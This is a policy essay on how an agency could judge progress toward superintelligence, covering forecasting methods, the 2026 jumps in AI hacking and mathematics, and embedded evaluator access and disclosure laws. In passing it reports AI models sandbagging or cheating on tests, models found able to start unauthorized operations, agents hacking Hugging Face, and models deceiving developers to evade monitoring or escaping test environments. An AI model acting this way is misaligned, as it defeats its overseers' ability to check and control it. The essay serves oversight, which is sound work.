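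An agency could put thousands of questions to AI forecasters every day at little cost. It could also ask the same question in forty wordings to see whether the answers agree, which human experts would be unlikely to tolerate. There is already a good case for using AI forecasters on questions that resolve within a year, such as whether a company will announce a larger training run.

The case for using AI forecasters is much weaker when the question is the date of superintelligence. They have no track record on events of that kind, and they were trained on the same published forecasts that an agency would want them to check. Averaging ten forecasts cuts the typical error by about 68% if the errors are independent, but by only about 9% if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8. Ten models that were all trained on *AI 2027* are probably closer to the second case.

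The models also come from the companies whose progress the agency would be assessing. A company could train its model to give reassuring answers about AI, and the model's good record of forecasting elections and oil prices would not reveal this. Improving the models' forecasting skill might not help much either. Astral Codex Ten raises the possibility that the best human forecasters are already near the limit of how predictable world events are, in which case AI forecasters will level off at or slightly above human accuracy.

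### A panel to decide whether AGI has arrived

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that if OpenAI declared it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel confirmed AGI, so a lot of money depended on the panel's decision. The companies' announcement did not define AGI or name any panelists.

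In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft removed most of the panel's financial importance. Under their revised agreement, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of how far its technology advances. Both companies had excellent lawyers and a strong interest in a clear answer, but they tied the payments to a date and a sum of money rather than to a ruling on AGI.

OpenAI would have gained from such a panel finding that AGI had arrived, and Microsoft from a finding that it hadn't, so each had a reason to present evidence and challenge the other's. An agency's panel might lack this advantage. If it examined one company's system, the agency would have to appoint someone to argue the other side.

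Adding panelists helps only if they make different mistakes. If five panelists are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If all five rely on the same misleading demonstration, the majority does no better than one of them.

Some forecasting questions already depend on people's judgment of whether AGI exists. LEAP's AGI question resolves when more than half of the panel agrees that it does, and the 2022 tournament included a question on whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. These forecasts are partly predictions about people's standards. If LEAP's members demand more of AGI as models improve, their forecast date will move later even if progress has not slowed.

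### Whether short-range skill carries over

The main objection to relying on good forecasters is that they earned their records on ordinary questions, and superintelligence would be unlike anything they have forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute found some evidence on this in the 2022 tournament. It compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, including risk from AI, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

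An agency therefore can't settle the argument by comparing the two sides' records. But the result doesn't show that skill fails to carry over. Thirty-eight questions measure skill only roughly, which pulls the measured correlation toward zero. If the true correlation were 0.4, and skill accounted for a quarter of the variation in scores and luck for the rest, the expected measured correlation would be only 0.2 (0.4 × √0.25).

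Waiting to see whether superintelligence arrives would not settle much either. Suppose one expert gives it a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 and another gives it 10%. If it arrives by then, the evidence favors the first expert by six to one, but the forecast is no longer needed. If it doesn't, the evidence favors the second by only 2.25 to one (90% against 40%), which is too weak to resolve their disagreement.

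Supporters of forecasting reply that people who disagree about superintelligence usually also disagree about the next year, and that an agency can score those nearer predictions. LEAP's spring survey asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and the median answer was 3.4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This evidence against the slower forecasts arrived in less than three weeks.

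*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contained many predictions of this sort. Its scenario had AI go from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of its pace. They later raised that figure to roughly 75%. At a constant 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Forecasters grading themselves can be lenient, but they had published specific figures, so anyone else can repeat the exercise.

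Intermediate questions can't test every step of an argument. Suppose two experts both see a 60% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028. If that happens, one sees a 90% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years, and the other sees a 15% chance. Their overall estimates for superintelligence arriving this way are 54% and 9%, but they would get identical scores on every question up to the day research became automated.

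The questions closest to that day are also the hardest to score. The August model of Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance to a large speedup by November, which was a very bad forecast under a strict reading. But the outcome used to score it was an estimate they derived from METR's findings, and METR's own range was wide. An agency that wanted to score forecasts of research speed would first have to get companies to measure it the same way and let outsiders check the results.

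## What was forecast before the capability jumps of 2026

An agency can learn something about these methods without waiting for superintelligence, by checking them against the two large jumps AI made in 2026, one in hacking and one in mathematics. People had already published forecasts, trend lines and test results relevant to both. A fair comparison uses only what people knew or wrote before the jumps. It also includes forecast jumps that came late or not at all, because counting only the jumps that happened would favor forecasters who predict them too often.

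### Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. AISI, the UK institute, published its test results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. AISI also tested the model on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts.

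AISI then received a newer version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The increase from three to six could be luck, since a model with a true success rate of 45% would succeed three times or fewer in about 27% of sets of ten attempts and six times or more in about 26%. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that the older version had never completed, in three of ten attempts.

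Neither range had defenders watching the network, and setting off alarms did not count against the model. The results therefore show that Mythos Preview could take over a small, poorly defended network once it had a way in, but not that it could take over a bank's network.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Scores had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of this trend, with a score the line would have reached in November 2026. The 90% interval is 3 to 13 months, so the model was very likely ahead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

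Most of those benchmarks test whether a model can build a working attack on a flaw. Finding the flaw is a separate skill, and no public benchmark of it still left room for higher scores. Epoch AI instead looked at the number of serious flaws that 21 organizations recorded, which was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. A more capable model may not be the only reason for the rise, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free usage for the search, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, had already used several AI scanners on their code, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage is probably that it raises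 fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

Some skeptics had said that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. They were partly right, because several published results came from an early version that was close to GPT-5.5, and other comparisons used old benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. An agency with only the early version or only those benchmarks could have told legislators in good faith that there was no jump.

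### What officials could have expected

Public estimates of training compute gave no reason to expect the jump. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5 a year earlier, though they stressed their uncertainty. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos Preview does not break the trend once one accounts for its larger size. If so, an official who knew Anthropic's training plans could have expected an unusually capable model months in advance, but could not have told from the plans how much of the gain would be in hacking.

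AISI's own trend line correctly predicted that AI models would complete longer cyber tasks, but it underestimated the increase. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, could handle 16-minute tasks, so the slower rate would have led to tasks of about 28 minutes by April 2026 and the faster rate to about 40 minutes. Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. Other models may have been ahead of Sonnet 4.5 in September, which would raise the starting point, but AISI confirms that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. The February estimate was internal, so British officials had a sign of faster progress that the public did not have.

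Tests of earlier models also gave warning. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, never completed the 32-step test The Last Ones, but it got through 16 steps on average. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, calls Opus 4.6 a notable jump in its own right.

Experts and forecasters foresaw the danger but got the date wrong. The *International AI Safety Report*, which a panel of experts writes for governments, discussed AI hacking in largely hypothetical terms in 2025. According to Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, the 2026 edition covered real incidents, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level groups. The *AI 2027* scenario placed hacking skills like those of Mythos Preview in early 2027. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent grading of the scenario, judges that these skills arrived about a year earlier than that. Yet in February 2026 the scenario's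 writers still found it "unclear how good AIs are on their own" at hacking.

### Jumps that averages hide and scores create

A legislator who followed only general measures of AI progress could easily have missed the jump in hacking ability. AISI estimated that METR's time horizon for software tasks had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. Adding Mythos Preview to the data shortened that estimate only slightly, to 4 months.

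An average over many domains can hide a jump in one of them. Suppose an index gives equal weight to ten domains, each of which normally improves by one point a month. If one domain moves seven months ahead of its trend and the other nine stay on theirs, the index moves only 0.7 months ahead, which is well within the usual variation from one model to the next. The agency would have to publish each domain's trend separately to show the jump.

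The opposite error is to report a jump that comes from the scoring rule. Around 2022, researchers described abilities that seemed to appear suddenly once language models reached a certain size. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. For example, if a model's accuracy on each digit of a sum rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of getting all five digits right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement usually looked gradual.

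The scoring rule explains part of the Mythos jump. Complete takeovers of The Last Ones rose from none in ten attempts with Opus 4.6 to three in ten with the first version of Mythos Preview, but the average number of steps completed rose only from 16 to 22. The rule can't explain all of the jump, because the tests on which Mythos Preview gained most included two that give partial credit. Epoch's index counts the steps completed on AISI's ranges, and it includes ExploitBench, which gives credit for 16 levels of progress toward a full attack.

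Only the all-or-nothing score matters to a hospital, because a complete attack can shut it down while a partial one may do little damage. The partial score is more useful as a warning. In February, when no model could finish the attack, it already showed that one had got halfway through.

### Famous problems in mathematics

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as the most important unsolved questions in mathematics. In October, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately.

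On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, which is about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had verified it.

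Nearly every earlier forecast had put such results much further away. The median forecast in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of researchers was about 2054, about 28 years too late. The LEAP panel answered a similar question in August and September 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the panel, put the chance at 7% by December 2027.

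Those LEAP figures are close to a forecast that ignores AI and uses only the historical rate. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution is about 8% within two years and 18% within five. Many panelists with low forecasts cited this record. Others argued that competition problems, which models could already solve, need only known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem needs new concepts.

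Many panelists with low forecasts also had a procedural reason. The Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, so they thought a "yes" by 2027 or even 2030 was almost impossible however good AI became. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) similarly requires an AI system to solve the problem independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes result, the median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge worked with Claude, and a journal may take years to review 17 million lines of code, so that forecast could still be accurate under those rules. But an agency that relied on it would have misled Congress, which would want to know what AI can do rather than when a journal will publish a proof.

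None of these questions covered the Unique Games Conjecture, which isn't a Millennium problem. Forecasters tend to ask about the most famous problems. An agency that wanted early warning would do better to ask about many open problems of varying difficulty, because some of them would probably be solved before the famous ones.

Benchmarks gave more warning than forecasters did. FrontierMath is a set of math problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected AI to score 75% on it by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. According to Todd, the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Anyone who watched the benchmark during those nine months could see that the forecasts were too low. It was harder to know what the scores implied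 for unsolved problems. Todd had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that require a new insight, which was reasonable because no benchmark had measured the gap.

One of the best forecasts came from the head of Google DeepMind, who had a stake in the answer. In January 2025 he said that the company, working with a team of mathematicians, was close to solving a Millennium problem and might do so within "a year or year and a half". People later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI solved it first, about 20 months after his statement. In June 2025 the president of the Clay institute had said that AI was still a long way from contributing anything serious on the Millennium problems. The LEAP panelists knew of both statements, and those with high forecasts often treated the DeepMind statement as strong evidence. They had no way to tell whether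 he was reporting real progress or promoting the company, though an official who could inspect the work might have been able to.

### *AI 2027* as a check for false alarms

The *AI 2027* scenario contains dozens of dated predictions of rapid change, which makes it a good place to look for false alarms. Its clearest early miss was the prediction that AI agents would solve 85% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by mid-2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the best actual score at 74.5%. Respondents to a forecasting survey also overestimated progress on the benchmark, expecting 88% by the end of 2025 when the result was 81%.

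*Checking in on AI-2027*, from autumn 2025, graded the same prediction more favorably. It credits Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82% at the end of September, a month late and three points short, and calls the forecast "remarkably close". Under the other grading, the predicted jump had not come by the end of the year. The two gradings differ even about a single model, Claude Opus 4.1, which scores 74.5% in one and 80% in the other. The higher figures probably come from letting the model make several attempts at each problem and submit the best.

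In the scenario, the leading American company was also three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real lead at two months or less. The scenario also had the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August by the same forecasting group, acknowledges that this seems not to have happened. The scenario underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion.

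In February 2026, the writers estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their April 2025 scenario. By August, their estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had forecast for five months later. On this measure, the scenario was a better forecast than their August 2026 model, which was based on much more data but assigned a very low probability to such a speedup.

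In April 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker* counted 27 of 53 predictions from the AI 2027 scenario as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and only four as behind. It also reports that most of the scenario's predictions about capabilities are running late. Both can be true only if many of the late predictions are among the 13 labeled "emerging". Excluding the nine predictions that nobody can test yet, the scenario's success rate is 87% if those 13 are also left out and 61% if they count as misses. An agency that graded its own forecasts would also be tempted to create a category for awkward cases.

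Other records suggest that AI forecasters often predict things that don't happen. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and found 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. *Situational Awareness, a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, four as open or too early to judge, and one, that open models would fade, as clearly wrong.

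### The methods side by side

In the table, "silent" means the method produced no usable public forecast of the event. Measures of AI research automation have no column because they concern the pace of research rather than any one field.

| Event | Training compute | Benchmark trends | Earlier tests | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting flaws, April 2026 | Silent | Partly foreseen, about seven months too late | Partly foreseen, since Opus 4.6 got halfway through the range | Partly foreseen, about a year too late |
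| Famous mathematics problems solved, September to November 2026 | Silent | Partly foreseen, from the rise in FrontierMath scores | Silent, since danger tests don't cover mathematics | Missed, with a few exceptions |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, which came late | Silent | Silent | Silent | Missed, since they expected it too early |

Three cases are too few to rank the methods. A method that predicts half of all jumps would miss both 2026 jumps a quarter of the time, even if the two were unrelated. They were probably related, because the same few companies produced both with similar training methods. Both also became famous partly because they surprised people, so they make forecasting look worse than a random sample of events would. Forecasters did better on less dramatic progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for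 that year's benchmarks of AI research skill were mostly close.

A few cases are still enough to show that a survey of a thousand published AI researchers can be off by decades, and that an official trend line fitted in February can fail by April. An agency that gave Congress a date from either source would need to attach a much wider range than the source did.

The British government had about two months' warning of the jump in AI hacking ability from its own revised trend and the results for Opus 4.6, but neither showed how large the jump would be. Defenders got more time from Anthropic's decision to restrict the model than from any forecast. That extra time depended on one company's caution, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed The Last Ones too, in three of ten attempts.

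In mathematics, the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 preceded the Navier–Stokes result by about nine months. The Riemann hypothesis had a more specific precursor. On October 19, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported an AI proof of a weaker version of it. Human experts had worked through that proof, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering". The full proof followed 32 days later.

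*AI 2027* gave the most advance warning, but a government that followed its timeline would have prepared too early for the coding agents of 2025 and about a year too late for autonomous hacking.

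## What an assessor needs to see inside a company

Some of the best early evidence of the 2026 jumps existed only inside companies. An official who had seen Anthropic's training plans could have known to expect an unusually capable model, and someone who had inspected Google DeepMind's work on Navier–Stokes might have known how seriously to take its leader's prediction. An agency's ability to assess how close AI is to superintelligence therefore depends heavily on what companies let it see.

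### From the public product to the research staff

Anyone with an account can test a company's public product, but a failed test may only mean that the model refused or that the tester used poor tools. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face points out that better surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

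An assessor with early access to a model can check the developer's claims about it and perhaps warn Congress before the public gets it. OpenAI has supported outside tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4, and Executive Order 14409 created early access for the federal government.

Testing a version of the model without safeguards lets an assessor check a claim that the model lacks a dangerous skill. The public version may refuse to attack a network even if it could easily break in.

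The model's raw reasoning, which public products often hide or summarize, helps an assessor tell whether a low score was a real failure or deliberate underperformance, and whether a high score came from cheating. This written reasoning has become less informative, however, as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

An assessor with access to the weights can train the model further and measure how much a modest effort improves its abilities. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition of superintelligence covers AI that someone can "easily" modify to have certain traits, and an agency can't properly test that clause without modifying the model. With the training data, the assessor can check whether a higher benchmark score reflects a jump in ability or answers the model had already seen.

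Access to internal models lets an agency check whether a company's public model is its best. Without it, an agency can't rule out that an unreleased system can do something no released system can. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorized operations, for example to acquire more computing power.

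Research logs show who proposed an experiment, who wrote the code and how often a person had to step in. An outsider could use them to check Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development. Testing the model can't replace the logs, because a company may not use a model for everything the model can do.

Compute accounts show how a company divides its chips between training, experiments and customers. They would reveal an unusually large training run, and they help explain changes in the speed of research. Suppose research has become twice as fast. If the company also has three times as many chips for research, then by Greenblatt's rule the chips account for a factor of 1.64 (3^0.45), and researchers would only have to be about 1.4 times as productive to explain the rest. If the number of chips hasn't changed, researchers must be about 3.5 times as productive. An agency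 would need to see the accounts to tell these cases apart.

Staff interviews can reveal causes that don't appear in any record. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. Interviews and polls are less reliable for numbers. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

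Even with complete access, an agency would learn only what the company knows. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

### Models that the public hasn't seen

Until recently, outside testers often received the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on unreleased models, so a test at release would have come after the attack.

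A test at release is also too narrow if the company releases a weaker version of the model than its researchers use. If the company never releases its strongest model, the test misses that model completely.

No public data show how large the gap between internal and public models usually is, but there are some examples. The models that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad were unreleased. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and launched a model of the same class for general use on June 9, nine weeks later (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). The full delay was longer because Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before the announcement. According to Brinsa, METR also used the date a model became available to most employees in its investigation at Anthropic. This let METR place a model that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the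 public ones.

A release delay of a given length hides more when progress is faster. Suppose a company uses each model internally for three months before releasing it. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the company's newest internal model can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its newest public one can. If the pace doubles, the ratio rises to 3.2. An agency that tests only released models would then fall further behind when Congress most needed a warning.

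### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it wants outsiders to see the information and publish their conclusions.

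According to EconoTimes, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. They may publish their findings, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. The company can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, but it also decides whether information falls into one.

METR's investigation of how fast Anthropic was progressing, which ended two weeks after the announcement, shows how much redactions can matter. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and could decline individual requests. It shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to them. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it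 could and could not discuss. Even so, METR said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had no redactions that were important to its conclusions, except where it noted them. But that report was about whether models might misbehave, and evidence about the pace of progress is probably harder to publish, because whatever explains one company's speed could help a rival catch up. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". An agency assessing the distance to superintelligence would therefore need the evidence that companies most want to keep secret.

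Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some of those employees.

The objection about METR's closeness to Anthropic has some force, but METR has criticized the company publicly. In May 2026, METR wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR took no payment for its later investigation, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny. METR also raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it has other sources of money. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic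 compares its embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, but Anthropic can dismiss its evaluators, a power banks don't have over their examiners.

Anthropic's second partner is the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in the technology's success. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could help.

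### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly pledged employee-level access in September 2026. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as partners. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but says the program does not meet Altman's commitment. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers also think the program falls far short.

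Transluce, a nonprofit research lab and one of the four assessors, agrees that the access is limited. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and each request for more access. Transluce will publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

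Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce found that an internal model was far ahead of anything on sale, it would tell the committee but not the public.

Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The confirmation requirement helps prevent mistakes based on one person's recollection, but it also gives the company some control over what the public learns from interviews.

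METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and stress-test the systems that monitor its models. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, will help watch and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. All four assessments concern whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work. None is meant to measure how fast OpenAI is approaching superintelligence, so a similar program would need a different assignment to answer Congress's question.

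### What governments can demand

Under the U.S. Senate bill S. 2938, the Energy Department could request a system's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and details of its training and design. The list isn't exhaustive, but it concerns individual systems and doesn't mention staff interviews or company-wide records of compute use. A company could argue that these go beyond what the department needs. Congress could avoid that dispute by adding them to the list.

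A company that refused would pay at least $1 million a day and could not deploy the system. A year of minimum fines would total $365 million, about 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion, roughly Anthropic's size. The deployment ban is a stronger threat, except to a company that planned to use the system only in-house.

The European Union already has legal powers of this kind, which the European Commission exercises through its AI Office. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to help, and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be almost $2 billion for the same company.

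The AI Office's main weakness is that the act applies to models on the European market. A recital, which guides how courts read the act, excludes a developer's own model if the developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only does AI research might be excluded. The AI Office could therefore have strong powers over a company's public models but uncertain powers over its best model, if the company uses that model only for internal research.

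| Arrangement | Internal models | Who can refuse access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's investigation at Anthropic | Scores and records, no direct testing | Anthropic | METR, but Anthropic can redact |
| Transluce at OpenAI | At least one | OpenAI | Transluce, but OpenAI can redact, and nothing on internal-only models |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected unreleased models | OpenAI | Apollo, but OpenAI can request redactions |
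| S. 2938 (proposed) | Yes, if trained with more than 10^26 operations | Nobody, without a fine | The Energy Department, which would classify the testing |
| EU AI Act | Uncertain | Nobody, without risking a fine | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay of a few months may be reasonable for a security flaw, but it could make a finding about the pace of progress useless.

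### What state laws require companies to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they manage risks from models they use internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

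Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect on the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

IFP finds that the California and New York laws don't require any disclosures specific to automated AI research. The Illinois law follows the same pattern. A company could comply with all three without revealing what share of its research is done by AI or how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones. IFP also says that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. California's law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. But the law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring,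 so a regulator might have disputed IFP's reading.

Two bills in Congress would require companies to disclose more about their internal models. The FRONTIER Act would require periodic confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report on any internal model that, "when unprompted", has shown it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. Read literally, "unprompted" could exclude most of the evidence, because companies usually learn that a model can do research by asking it to.

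### Five kinds of information

IFP lists five categories of information that would help policymakers and the public understand automated AI research.

| Category | Example | How IFP would have companies disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| General capabilities and the science of AI | How much more training improves a model | Voluntarily |
| Capabilities relevant to AI research | Scores for generating and prioritizing hypotheses | Voluntarily |
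| The company's automation of its own research | How often people review AI's work | Voluntarily |
| Risk management and incidents | A report that a model escaped its test environment | By law |
| Rules for model behavior | OpenAI's Model Spec | By law |

The second and third categories matter most for judging how close a company is to fully automated research, but IFP does not want a law requiring companies to publish them. It argues that voluntary publication would restore an older norm, under which OpenAI published the design and training details of GPT-3 in 2020. IFP also believes that leading companies in the United States and China already understand most of the general technical information, so publishing it wouldn't change who is ahead, though a few breakthroughs might be exceptions. More generally, IFP wants policies that do little harm if the risks turn out to be small and that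 avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that people could misuse.

These are fair reasons to be careful about mandatory publication, but voluntary publication lets each company choose its own measures. A company could announce the share of its code that AI writes and leave out how much of that code its researchers throw away. Companies would also use different methods, so an agency couldn't add up or compare the results.

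Confidential reporting to the government could avoid some of these problems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics and identifies four as promising for such reporting: how companies divide their compute, how much of their research spending goes to capital rather than labor, how they use AI in high-stakes decisions, and how often AI systems try to subvert controls. The government might publish only industry-wide totals, but these give little protection when few companies report. If only two reported, each could subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's.

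IFP also recommends placing staff from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, inside the companies. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a similar arrangement, modeled on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, along with regular government interviews of AI company employees.

### Trade secrets and stolen weights

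Companies have good reasons to limit access. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but defended them because the missing details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up. Helping rivals speed up could also be a safety problem, because less careful companies may adopt a published method that doubles the pace of research.

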